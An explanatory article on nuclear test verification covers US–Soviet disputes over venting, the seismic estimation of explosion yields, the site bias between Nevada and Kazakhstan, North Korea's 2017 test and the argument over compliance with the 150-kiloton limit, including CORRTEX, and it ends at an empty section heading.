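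On 15 January 1965, American instruments picked up seismic signals from an underground test in the Semipalatinsk area of Kazakhstan. Four days later the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that the United States had also detected radioactive material vented by the test, in amounts too small to expose anyone measurably, and that the State Department had asked the Soviet government for information. Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed* identifies the test as Chagan and calls it a treaty violation that caused fallout over Japan. Chagan was an excavation experiment in which Soviet engineers buried a charge of about 140 kt shallow enough to blast a crater for a reservoir, so some radioactive material was certain to escape.

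The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, came to the State Department on 22 January to complain about an American test of a reactor called Kiwi. He said his complaint had nothing to do with the American inquiry, but remarked that the two events were perhaps similar in that "both may have been accidents", according to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Four days later the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson replied that engineers had sped up the reactor until it burned itself out, to study reactor safety, and that this was nothing like a nuclear explosion. Dobrynin cited the treaty's ban on "any other nuclear explosion" and made clear he was not convinced.

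On 4 February the director of the CIA briefed Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the Soviet test. Warner (1965) recorded in *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* that Senator Bourke Hickenlooper considered the test a deliberate violation, but accepted that others might judge it differently. Air samples could not settle that disagreement because they showed that debris had escaped, but not how far the Soviet engineers had expected it to travel.

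The United States had a serious leak of its own on 18 December 1970, from a test in Nevada called Baneberry. Keeny's *Venting from AEC Nuclear Test of December 18, 1970 (BANEBERRY)* (1971) reports that radioactive material began to escape from a crack in the ground about three and a half minutes after the explosion. The cloud rose to 8,000 feet, and 86 workers needed decontamination, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

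Canada then told the American government that it had detected debris. Its representative conceded that the readings did not prove the debris came from Nevada but thought it probable, because the radioactivity came from "fresh venting". Keeny reported that the Canadians raised the matter orally and in a low-key way. They planned no formal protest and did not regard the leak as a violation, although the treaty's wording would have supported that charge. The Soviet government also complained, on 6 January 1971, but did not claim to have detected any debris. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended testing in Nevada while it investigated. Possible causes included unusual geology and an unexpectedly high yield.

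Washington and Moscow usually kept such complaints private. A State Department document published by the National Security Archive describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise ventings, to avoid public criticism of nuclear testing in general. Diplomats delivered the complaints in person. By January 1975 the United States had raised 17 Soviet explosions this way, and that month it added two more, according to the State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State*.

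The Soviet government replied in March 1975 that it was taking measures to comply. The Americans answered in June that this was not enough, and in July the Soviets said they had nothing to add, according to *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State* (1975). *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State* reports that at the June meeting American officials told the Soviet diplomat Vorontsov that they expected his government to succeed in complying as well as to take measures.

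The United States complained again in December. The Soviet reply, which Vorontsov delivered in April 1976, denied any violation and added that Soviet monitors had found radioactive products from American tests of 3 January and 4 February. The State Department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976) gives the text and notes that the December complaint had called the Soviet leaks "inconsistent with the provisions" of the treaty without directly alleging a violation.

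In 1987 both governments made their accusations in public. The State Department said that debris from a Soviet test on 25 February had left Soviet territory, in violation of the treaty. According to *Soviet N-test attacked*, a newspaper report from that March, officials would not describe the fallout because doing so would reveal how they had gathered the intelligence. Other governments therefore could not check the charge.

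The Soviet Union in turn formally protested American tests in February and March. Its spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, said that the isotopes Soviet monitors had found must be American because no other state had been testing at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say*. But the Soviet Union had itself conducted a test on 25 February.

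## Seismic waves: from ground motion to kilotons

Once testing moved underground, foreign aircraft rarely collected enough debris for analysis, and analysts estimated yields mainly from seismic waves, the vibrations that explosions and earthquakes send through the ground. They could measure these waves quite precisely, but converting the measurements into kilotons was harder, because an explosion in Kazakhstan shakes distant instruments about twice as strongly as one of the same yield in Nevada.

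### P waves, Rayleigh waves and Lg waves

An underground explosion pushes outward on the rock in all directions. This produces P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior by compressing and stretching rock, much as sound travels through air. It also produces Rayleigh waves, which roll along the surface, and Lg waves, which stay within the outer layers of a continent.

American analysts relied mostly on P waves for Soviet tests, because seismometers can detect them at great distances even from small explosions. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, stations more than 2,000 km away may miss the Rayleigh waves from a test below 50 kt. Lg waves from small tests are also weak.

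A tiny fraction of an explosion's energy turns into seismic waves, and that fraction varies with the rock and how the explosive is placed in it. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, compared the signals from hundreds of chemical explosions with the strongest signal that hard rock allows for a charge of the same size. Mining and construction blasts typically moved the ground a hundredth to a thirtieth as much. Miners usually fire many small charges in sequence, whereas a weapon tester fires one charge deep in solid rock, which makes the signal stronger and more predictable.

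### From a seismogram to a magnitude

Seismologists express the size of the P wave as a body-wave magnitude, mb, on a logarithmic scale. For each station they calculate

mb = log(A/T) + B

A is the largest swing of the ground, from peak to trough, in the first few seconds of the P wave. Analysts divide out the instrument's magnification and express A in nanometres (billionths of a metre). T is the duration of one cycle of that swing, usually between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. B corrects for distance, since the wave weakens as it travels, and comes from tables that seismologists compiled from many earlier events.

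Suppose a station records a swing of 100 nanometres with a period of one second, and the tables give a correction of 3.7 for its distance. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so mb is 2 + 3.7 = 5.7. A swing ten times as large would give 6.7.

Stations usually measure different magnitudes for the same explosion. Soft ground under a seismometer can amplify the wave, and irregularities deep in the Earth focus it toward some places and away from others. Analysts can use past events to estimate how far a station tends to read high or low, and correct for it. In data from the International Seismological Centre, individual readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units before this correction and 0.1 to 0.15 after it. The National Research Council, however, described a typical scatter of at least 0.3 units even with station corrections.

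The analysts then average the readings from the stations. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 25 stations has a standard error of about 0.03. The stations need to be in many directions from the explosion, because irregularities near it can raise or lower the readings across a whole continent.

Averaging across stations can overstate the signal from a small explosion, because only stations that receive an unusually strong signal will detect it. Voytan, Lay and colleagues, in *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (2019), found this bias when they compared North Korea's first test, in 2006, with its largest, in 2017. Their usable high-frequency records of the 2006 test all came from one group of seismometers in Australia, where P waves arrive unusually strong. A simple average over all stations made the 2017 signal appear 9 times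 as strong as the 2006 signal. When they used only stations that had recorded both tests, the ratio rose to 35.

### From magnitude to kilotons

The last step uses a line fitted to explosions of known yield:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude, measured from P waves or another kind of wave, and Y is the yield in kilotons. A is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, and B is the amount by which magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold. In the formula for mb, A and B stood for ground motion and the distance correction. The bias correction allows for differences between test sites.

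In 1988 the constants that the US government used were still classified, but seismologists have published their own. The National Research Council quotes a pair of lines for tests below 150 kt in close contact with the surrounding rock:

Nevada: mb = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y

Each line includes the correction for its site. For an explosion in Nevada with an mb of 5.7, log Y is (5.7 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86, or 2.13, so the yield is about 134 kt. In Kazakhstan, the same magnitude gives a log Y of (5.7 − 4.45) ÷ 0.77, or 1.62, so the yield is about 42 kt. An analyst who used the Nevada line for a Kazakh test would overestimate its yield more than threefold.

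The US government corrected for the difference by shifting its whole magnitude-yield line up or down by a fixed amount. Leaving out the shift multiplies the estimated yield by 10 raised to the power of the shift divided by the line's slope. Khalturin and colleagues give a slope of 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan. At that slope, an offset of 0.35 magnitude units makes the yield appear 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, times too large. Even an offset of 0.1 units makes it appear 36% too large.

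A fixed shift is only an approximation, because the gap between the two sites' lines above narrows from 0.58 units at 1 kt to 0.38 units at 150 kt. The government chose its value to suit yields near the 150 kt treaty limit, so that value could be wrong for much smaller tests.

### Why hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves

Most of the gap comes from the upper mantle, the layer of rock beneath the crust. Under Nevada and much of the western United States, this layer is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more of a wave's energy. P waves from a Nevada test have to pass through it to reach distant seismometers. The mantle under the Kazakh site is old and cold, so P waves lose little energy there. A seismometer in Norway therefore records a larger swing from a Kazakh explosion than from an equal one in Nevada.

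Seismologists checked this with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot layer. Analysts measure these waves at a period of about 20 seconds, where differences in the rock matter less. Among explosions with equal Rayleigh waves, those in Nevada had P-wave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 units lower than Soviet ones. Larger Soviet explosions would not explain this gap, because they would have produced stronger Rayleigh waves as well as stronger P waves.

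Rayleigh waves have problems too. An explosion can release stress that had built up in the surrounding rock, which adds earthquake-like waves to the signal. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* avoided most of this problem by calibrating on Kazakh tests that had released little stress, but still found a large bias between Nevada and Central Asia. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) found that an explosion's depth also significantly affects the strength of its surface waves. They consider yields calculated from surface waves to be of poor quality.

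*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) lists several kinds of evidence for a bias besides Rayleigh waves. P waves running along the top of the mantle travel at 7.9 km/s under Nevada and at 8.2 to 8.3 km/s under the Soviet sites, a sign of hotter rock in Nevada. P waves that come up through hot mantle also arrive late, and the delay is closely related to how much strength they lose. Evernden and Marsh derived a bias of 0.45 units from published arrival times at Semipalatinsk. A method based on the mix of fast and slow vibrations in the signal gave 0.35.

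American seismologists argued for years about the size of the correction. Comparisons of stations in the western and eastern United States suggested values from 0.1 to 0.3 magnitude units. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a figure of 0.3 to 0.4 became widely accepted only after the seismologist Otto Nuttli published his work on Lg waves, which also avoid the hot layer. In Nevada the Lg magnitude was 0.31 units higher than the P-wave magnitude, while in Kazakhstan the two nearly agreed. This implied a bias of around 0.35, and measurements at both test sites in 1988 supported that figure.

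The estimated yields depended heavily on the choice of correction. Evernden and Marsh use the Nevada formula log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95 for large explosions, and the largest Soviet tests of the period had an mb of about 6.2. Without a correction, the formula gives 630 kt. Subtracting the 0.2 units that the US government adopted in 1977 from mb lowers the estimate to about 350 kt, and subtracting 0.45 units lowers it to about 175 kt. The dispute over Soviet compliance with the 150 kt limit was largely about the size of this correction.

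Estimates of training compute from a building's power use have a similar weakness, because a conversion worked out at one company's data centres may not hold at another's.

### The Rainier relation

In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, its first fully contained underground nuclear test, in Nevada. Seismologists combined its signal with those from a series of chemical explosions to draw the first line relating seismic magnitude to yield.

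The Rainier line mattered to the test ban talks that opened in Geneva the next year because it let negotiators estimate how many earthquakes a year would be at least as large as, say, a 5 kt explosion. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the weaker the signal from an explosion of a given yield, the more earthquakes a monitoring system would have to tell apart from it.

It rested on a single nuclear test, and further American tests in the Hardtack II series suggested it was wrong. The two sides could not agree on a replacement. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* counts this among the reasons the early talks on a comprehensive ban failed.

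Soviet scientists had evidence that Nevada was unusual, but it did not persuade the Americans. In March 1960 they set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan, and the Soviet delegation reported that the signal matched that of a 5 kt explosion "under RAINIER conditions". The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets had given no supporting details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet statement understandable now that the difference between the sites is known. According to the magnitude-yield lines they quote, 660 tons in the rock of Semipalatinsk would produce the same magnitude as about 3 kt in Nevada. If the Kyrgyz rock carried seismic waves as well as the rock at Semipalatinsk, this bias would account for much of the gap between 660 tons and 5 kt.

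### Combining methods

For explosions in Nevada, where yields were known, the Office of Technology Assessment compared the random error of three methods. The factor of uncertainty was 1.45 for P waves alone and 1.74 for Lg waves. The third method used seismic moment, a measure of the force at the explosion that seismologists calculate from surface waves. This method can account for the release of stored stress, but its factor was 2.13. A weighted average of all three methods had a factor of 1.33.

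The improvement comes from errors partly cancelling. The factors correspond to errors of 0.161, 0.241 and 0.328 on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the best average weights each method by one over the square of its error, and the error of the result is

1 ÷ √(1/0.161² + 1/0.241² + 1/0.328²) = 0.124

Since 10^0.124 is 1.33, this reproduces the published figure. The combined estimate gives P waves 59% of the weight, Lg waves 27% and seismic moment 14%. For an estimate of 150 kt, the 95% range is 70 to 320 kt with seismic moment alone and 113 to 200 kt with all three.

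Bias does not cancel in this way. If an analyst applied the same weights to a Kazakh test but forgot the 0.35-unit correction to the P waves, the P-wave yield would be 2.9 times too high. Because that yield has 59% of the weight, the combined estimate would be about 1.9 times too high if the other two methods were unbiased, well outside the stated factor of 1.33. The formulas for those two methods also came from Nevada, so they too need adjusting for use in Kazakhstan, and in 1988 nobody knew by how much.

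If two methods give different yields for the same explosion, at least one of them is wrong. This happened with Soviet tests, for which P waves and Rayleigh waves gave different yields. But analysts cannot tell from the disagreement how large a correction should be unless at least one method has been calibrated against explosions of known yield.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the combined method would have a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large tests in Kazakhstan. It expected this to fall to 1.3 if both governments measured some explosions there independently and used them for calibration. Soviet seismologists told their American colleagues that they could already achieve 1.2 at their own site.

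### British and Norwegian measurements

Research groups in Britain and Norway showed how precise seismic measurements from abroad could be. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied 96 explosions between 1965 and 1988 at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union had held its largest tests since 1976. They combined magnitudes from a worldwide network with P waves from four British-designed arrays in Scotland, Canada, India and Australia. An array is a group of seismometers spread over several kilometres or more, whose readings analysts can average to reduce noise. They also measured Lg waves at two larger arrays, NORSAR in Norway and Gräfenberg in West Germany.

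The Norwegian array had up to 42 working sensors. For strong signals, the random error of their average Lg magnitude was below 0.01 units. That figure reflects only how closely the sensors agreed with one another, so Ringdal and Marshall also compared the two arrays. For the 35 explosions with the best data, the differences between the German readings and the values predicted from the Norwegian readings had a standard deviation of only 0.031 units. Ringdal and Fyen (1991) describe later work with stations in China and the Soviet Union, in which even a single station could measure the Lg magnitude of a Semipalatinsk test to about 0.03 units. By the slope that Ringdal and Marshall used, that is an error of about 8% in yield.

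The Lg waves also revealed a bias within the test site. Explosions in the southwest of Shagan River had P-wave magnitudes 0.15 units higher, relative to their Lg magnitudes, than explosions in the northeast. An analyst who used only P waves could therefore conclude that two tests of equal yield, a few kilometres apart, differed by almost 50%. Ringdal (1989) compared the P waves with yields the Soviets had published and found the same difference, which suggests that the P waves varied across the site while the Lg waves did not.

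These measurements were excellent for comparing one Soviet test with another, but Ringdal and Marshall needed a known yield to convert them to kilotons. The only one they had was for Chagan, the January 1965 test that blasted a crater for a reservoir, and they calculated it from the size of the crater. A Soviet publication gave the crater radius for such explosions as 51 × Y^(1/3.4) metres, where Y is the yield in kilotons. Chagan's crater had a radius of 204 metres, four times 51, so its yield was 4^3.4, or 111 kt.

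Chagan was a poor reference because it broke through the surface, unlike the other 95 tests. A wave that goes straight up from a buried explosion normally reflects off the surface and follows the direct wave down, adding to it. At Chagan the reflection was different, so Ringdal and Marshall raised its mb from 5.87 to 6.00 to make it comparable. They also had no Norwegian or German Lg record of the test and had to infer one.

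Any error in the reference yield would change all the other yields by the same proportion. If Chagan released 140 kt, the figure now usually given, then every yield in the study should be about a quarter higher. But for a test in September 1988, Ringdal and Marshall obtained 113 to 117 kt, close to the 115 to 122 kt that two other seismologists had published, so some calibration errors may have offset one another.

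The Norwegian and German arrays were more than 4,000 km from the test site and could measure Lg waves reliably only from explosions above about 30 to 40 kt. Measuring them from smaller tests required closer stations.

### North Korea's test of 2017

A site without a known yield still poses much the same problem, even though seismic networks now have far more instruments and computers can model whole waveforms. On 3 September 2017, North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test in a tunnel under Mount Mantap at Punggye-ri. Outside analysts had no independent yield for any of the five earlier tests there.

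The US Geological Survey put the mb at 6.3, and the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty put it at 6.1, since the two use different stations and procedures. Khalturin and colleagues quote mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for Semipalatinsk and mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada. Applied to the North Korean test, these lines give very different yields:

| Line used | mb 6.1 | mb 6.3 |
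|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 160 kt | 290 kt |
| Nevada | 490 kt | 870 kt |

Estimates published in the first days were nearly as far apart. The Diplomat's *North Korea's Sixth Test Was a 140 Kiloton Advanced Nuclear Device* (2017) reported 50 kt from the South Korean government, 70 kt from the Japanese government, 120 kt from NORSAR and 140 kt from US intelligence. Independent researchers' figures ranged from about 60 to more than 500 kt, depending on the seismic data they used and the depth they assumed. Within ten days the website 38 North raised its estimate from 120 to about 250 kt because of new seismic data, according to Bloomberg's *North Korea's Nuke Test May Have Been Twice as Strong as Thought* (2017).

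SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gave a preliminary range of 100 to 150 kt. It also warned against concluding from seismic data that the device was a hydrogen bomb, since confirming that would require radioactive debris.

Much of the uncertainty came from depth. The weight of the overlying rock squeezes the rock around a deep explosion and limits how far the explosion can push it outward. A large explosion deep underground can therefore produce the same seismic waves as a smaller one nearer the surface. Soviet and American testers usually buried their devices about as deep as needed to contain the debris, so depth rose fairly regularly with yield. But North Korea dug into the side of a mountain, where even a small test may have hundreds of metres of rock above it.

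Published estimates of the depth of the 2017 explosion range from 450 to 800 metres. *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment* (Pasyanos, 2021) uses a model in which the seismic moment per kiloton is inversely proportional to depth to the power of 0.44. In that model, assuming a depth of 800 metres instead of 450 raises the estimated yield by about 29%.

Voytan and colleagues narrowed down the depth by estimating the tunnel's route. Other researchers had located the explosion beneath the mountain, and satellite images showed the tunnel entrances. If the tunnel was level, the device was 790 metres below the surface, which gave a yield of 285 kt. If it sloped upward at 4% to drain water, the depth was 710 metres and the yield 250 kt, with the other assumptions unchanged.

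They estimated the yield in two ways. First, they used only the fastest vibrations at the start of the P wave, which the reflection from the surface hardly affects. They calculated how strong these should be for an explosion in granite, allowed for losses along the way, and found that a yield of 221 kt matched the records, with a range of 148 to 328 kt. Second, they compared the tests in pairs, searching for the yields and depths that would explain the differences between the two sets of seismograms. Their preferred yield from this method was 250 kt. *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model*, an earlier paper by three of the same seismologists (Chaves, Lay and Voytan, 2018), had found 230 kt, give or take 50, for an assumed depth of 750 metres.

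The yield estimate depended partly on how badly the explosion had broken up the rock above it. Broken rock would slow the reflected wave, so it would arrive later and interfere differently with the direct wave. With no extra damage assumed for the large 2017 explosion, the paired comparison gave 215 kt instead of 250 kt.

Pasyanos obtained higher figures from seismic moment. Two published measurements of the moment gave 367 and 303 kt, each with an uncertainty of a factor of 2, for a combined range of about 150 to 735 kt. Pasyanos had first tried the method on 18 Nevada explosions of known yield, where its typical error was also a factor of 2. The method needs no calibration at a new site, only a reasonable idea of the rock and the depth. Older surface-wave formulas were less reliable at new sites. Patton and Randall (2014) noted in *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships*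 that a formula from Nevada gave yields for North Korea's earlier tests about twice as high as those from P waves.

The estimates conflict less than they appear to. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019) reports that US intelligence usually attaches an uncertainty of a factor of 2 to its yields. The US estimate of 140 kt would then mean anything from 70 to 280 kt, a range that includes 250 kt. The early South Korean and Japanese estimates look too low compared with every later study described here.

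Seismologists know the ratios between the yields of the North Korean tests much better than the yields themselves, because waves from the same mountain reach each station along nearly the same path. Steven Gibbons, a geophysicist at NORSAR, told the American Geophysical Union that if North Korea disclosed that its second test of 2016 was exactly 25 kt, seismologists could calculate the other yields accurately. Voytan and colleagues had assumed 18.8 kt for that test. Using their ratios, a true yield of 25 kt would raise the estimate for the 2017 test from 250 to about 330 kt.

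## The 150-kiloton limit: accusation, calibration and compliance

Soon after the 150 kt limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that ran the seismic monitoring network began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. The Air Force was then estimating Soviet yields from seismic magnitudes, using a formula based on tests in Nevada and at the French site in the Sahara. The formula did not correct for the hot rock under those sites, which weakens seismic waves.

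An American test had already shown how far off the Nevada formula could be. In 1965 the United States fired an 80 kt device called Longshot under an Alaskan island, and the formula gave 300 kt. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the Air Force's scientific reviewers unanimously accepted the need for a correction in 1977 but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. The reviewers wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made it unlikely that an illegal test would pass as legal, but more likely that a legal test near the limit would look like a violation. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study of test ban verification and Paine worked for NRDC, so their history comes from one side of the dispute.

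### The charge

The Reagan administration made the accusation publicly in a March 1987 report to Congress, which found that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kt, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

Officials also argued that such violations would matter. Robert Barker, who led the American delegation on test limits, told the Senate in 1987 that most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried warheads in the 500 kt range. A secret test at 300 to 450 kt could therefore be militarily useful. Officials had doubted this in the 1970s, when Soviet warheads were much larger.

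The finding drew on other intelligence besides seismology, though a panel convened by the Defense Intelligence Agency considered the seismic evidence the most reliable. In June 1988 William Burns, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But a measurement too uncertain to prove compliance does not make a violation probable. The Bush administration's first report, in February 1990, said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

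### How large were the largest tests?

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kt under some methods. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. If a state tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kt and its rival measured each yield with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, random error alone would give a 92% chance that at least one estimate was 225 kt or more.

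The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated yields for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kt, averaging 152.7 kt. Adding surface waves lowered the average to 149.7 kt, almost exactly the limit.

That result is less conclusive than it looks. Only two of the six tests had usable surface-wave magnitudes, so the other four figures were still based on P waves. Sykes and colleagues had also subtracted 0.35 magnitude units from the P-wave readings, a value they chose to make the P waves agree with the surface waves. The agreement therefore partly resulted from that choice. With the official correction of 0.2 units, the P-wave average would have been about 235 kt.

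The case for 0.35 then depended on whether the surface waves gave the right yields. Evernden and Marsh used a surface-wave formula based on explosions of known yield in hard rock at many sites around the world, not just in Nevada. With a correction of 0.45 units, they found that the five largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kt and ranged from 155 to 195 kt. If all five had the same true yield, random error in the average was only 5 to 10 kt, too little to explain the excess over 150 kt.

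Evernden and Marsh offered three explanations. The tests might have been somewhat above the limit, the correction might need to be larger still, or the rock or a small error in the formula might have raised the readings. They expected the answer to lie in seismological details and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kt rather than 150. Their figures are consistent with a small violation but much harder to reconcile with tests at two or three times the limit.

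*Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* reports that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size. This clustering suggests that Soviet testers were keeping to a ceiling, although its estimated value still depends on the correction. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, reached a similar conclusion and judged the ceiling consistent with 150 kt.

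Soviet missiles provided a check that did not depend on surface waves. The CIA believed, on non-seismic evidence, that three new missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kt. Before the limit took effect, the Soviet Union carried out five tests of similar size on Novaya Zemlya that could have been trials of these warheads. Their estimated yields were 400 to 500 kt with a correction of 0.35 units, but 600 to 800 kt with a correction of 0.2, which matched no known Soviet warhead. This supports the larger correction for Novaya Zemlya, if the CIA's figures were right and Soviet designers tested the warheads at full yield. *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Sykes, 1987) also argues that compliance with the treaty had held back the development of Soviet warheads.

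### The rise after 1978

The accusers' second argument needed no site correction. In the first two years under the limit, the largest Kazakh tests had a magnitude of about 5.8. After that, the maximum rose to about 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's formula converts this 0.4-unit increase to a yield about 3.2 times as large. If the early tests had been at 150 kt, the later ones must have been near 475 kt.

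This argument assumes that Soviet testers were already testing at the limit in 1976. If the later tests were at 150 kt, the early ones were at about 47 kt, which the treaty allowed. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the largest Kazakh tests had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the limit took effect. The Soviet Union may also have moved its high-yield testing to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, where it had fired all its large tests before 1976. That would have raised the Kazakh maximum without breaching the limit.

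Soviet behaviour in the negotiations also counted against the charge of cheating. In 1987 Soviet diplomats offered to let American scientists measure an explosion at the Kazakh site. Analysts could use a known yield there to recalculate the yields of earlier tests as well as later ones, so a government that had been cheating would have risked exposure by making the offer. This argument rests on motives, though, so it could not settle how large the tests had been.

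### Could a state cheat within the margin of error?

Barker told the Senate that, with a factor of uncertainty of 2, a test estimated at 150 kt might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300 kt. This misstates the statistics. The 95% is the probability that the true yield lies somewhere between 75 and 300 kt, and it is much more likely to be near the middle of that range than at either end.

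The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that random error would give a cheat little cover. A 300 kt test had only about 1 chance in 40 of producing a reading of 150 kt or less. The chance that all readings would be that low fell to 1 in 1,600 for two such tests and 1 in 64,000 for three.

These odds make cheating look riskier than it was. As the Office acknowledged, a cheating state needs only a reading low enough to pass as an error, not one below 150 kt. Suppose the monitoring state makes an accusation only when a reading exceeds 300 kt, which happens with 1 in 40 tests at exactly 150 kt. A 300 kt test then escapes accusation half the time, and a 200 kt test about 87% of the time. A state that carried out ten 200 kt tests would have about a one-in-four chance that none of them read above 300 kt.

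The monitoring state can reduce the uncertainty by averaging all ten readings. If the errors are random and independent, the average has a factor of uncertainty of about 1.25. An average of 200 kt would then mean a true yield between 160 and 250 kt, which excludes 150. Random error therefore gives little protection to a state that cheats repeatedly, but it can hide one or two tests. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

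Multiplying the odds also treats each error as independent, but the Office said that most of the uncertainty in measuring Soviet tests near 150 kt came from the site correction. If an error in that correction made one 300 kt explosion appear to be 150 kt, it would do the same to the next.

This is why the Office treated an unrecognised bias as the real opportunity for cheating. For example, if American analysts had subtracted 0.45 units when the right figure was 0.35, their estimates for 200 kt tests would have averaged about 150 kt. To exploit this mistake, the Soviet Union would have had to know that the American estimates were too low. It knew its own yields, but the US government kept its conversion formula classified. Moscow would, if anything, have concluded from the American protests that the estimates were too high. The bias that critics of the official correction identified could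 produce false accusations but could not hide large Soviet tests.

### CORRTEX: measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration sought to resolve the uncertainty by measuring the explosions at the test site. It preferred a hydrodynamic method called CORRTEX, which times the shock wave as it spreads through the rock close to the bomb, while the rock still behaves like a fluid.

The crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into the new hole. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and short-circuits the cable at points closer and closer to the surface. A recorder above ground sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which shows how much of the cable is left. Analysts use that length and the distance between the holes to calculate the radius of the shock wave at each moment.

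A larger explosion drives the shock outward faster. The basic version of the method uses a formula that Los Alamos fitted to earlier tests:

R = 6.29 × Y^(1/3) × (t ÷ Y^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, Y the yield in kilotons and t the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond the radius is 15.1 metres for a 150 kt explosion and 15.9 metres for a 200 kt one. Because the difference is so small, the crew has to know exactly where the cable is. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a one-metre error in the distance changes the estimate by about 50 kt.

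The formula works only for a short time after detonation. For a 150 kt explosion, analysts use readings taken between about 0.5 and 2.6 milliseconds, when the radius depends relatively little on the type of rock. For Piledriver, a 62 kt American test in granite, readings from the right interval gave about 60 kt, according to van der Vink and Paine, but a wider interval gave an average of 110 kt. In a small test in loose sediment, the formula gave only about 60% of the true yield. The apparent yield can also change by a factor of three or four if the device sits at one end of a long canister, because energy rushes to the other end.

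In 1986 the administration said CORRTEX would have an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for tests above 50 kt in rock types familiar to American testers. It had tried CORRTEX with the cable in a separate hole only four times, all in Nevada. In public, officials often left out the condition about rock types. They also described CORRTEX as a direct measurement of yield, although it infers yield from ground motion, as seismology does.

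CORRTEX also required far more cooperation. Foreign staff would spend about ten weeks at the site before each test. They would need to examine the rock and the outside of the bomb's canister, and their cables could pick up an electromagnetic pulse that revealed details of the bomb's design, although engineers could build the recorder so that it did not capture the pulse. Nobody could use CORRTEX to find a secret test, because the cable had to be in place beforehand. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* (1988) adds that significant engineering problems made such methods hard to use under a much lower limit.

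Frank Gaffney, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, wrote in 1988 that people in the government who wanted to slow further limits on testing regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues". Work on CORRTEX, which could not police a complete ban, took time away from negotiating one. These motives do not make the method inaccurate, but they help explain why the standard for adequate verification tightened. In 1974 the US government had accepted an uncertainty of a factor of 2 at 90% confidence, which is looser than a factor of 2 at the usual 95%. By the late 1980s it was asking for a factor of 1.3.

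The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that calibrated seismology could match that figure. One or two explosions measured with CORRTEX might supply the calibration, after which the foreign crews could go home. The table shows what the different factors would mean for a monitoring state that accuses only when a reading is so high that a 150 kt test would produce one at least that high only once in 40 times. It treats all error as random.

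| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Reading that triggers an accusation | Chance of catching one 200 kt test | Chance of catching one 300 kt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismology, as officially stated | 2 | 300 kt | 13% | 50% |
| Combined seismic methods, uncalibrated | 1.5 (the Office gave 1.5 to 1.6) | 225 kt | 28% | 92% |
| Calibrated seismology, or CORRTEX | 1.3 | 195 kt | 57% | over 99% |

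Combining the seismic methods would have achieved most of the improvement in detecting a test at twice the limit, without foreign staff at the test site. For a 200 kt test, reducing the uncertainty factor from 1.5 to 1.3 doubles the chance of detection. Whether that reduction was worthwhile depended on how much a state could gain from a single test one-third above the limit.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

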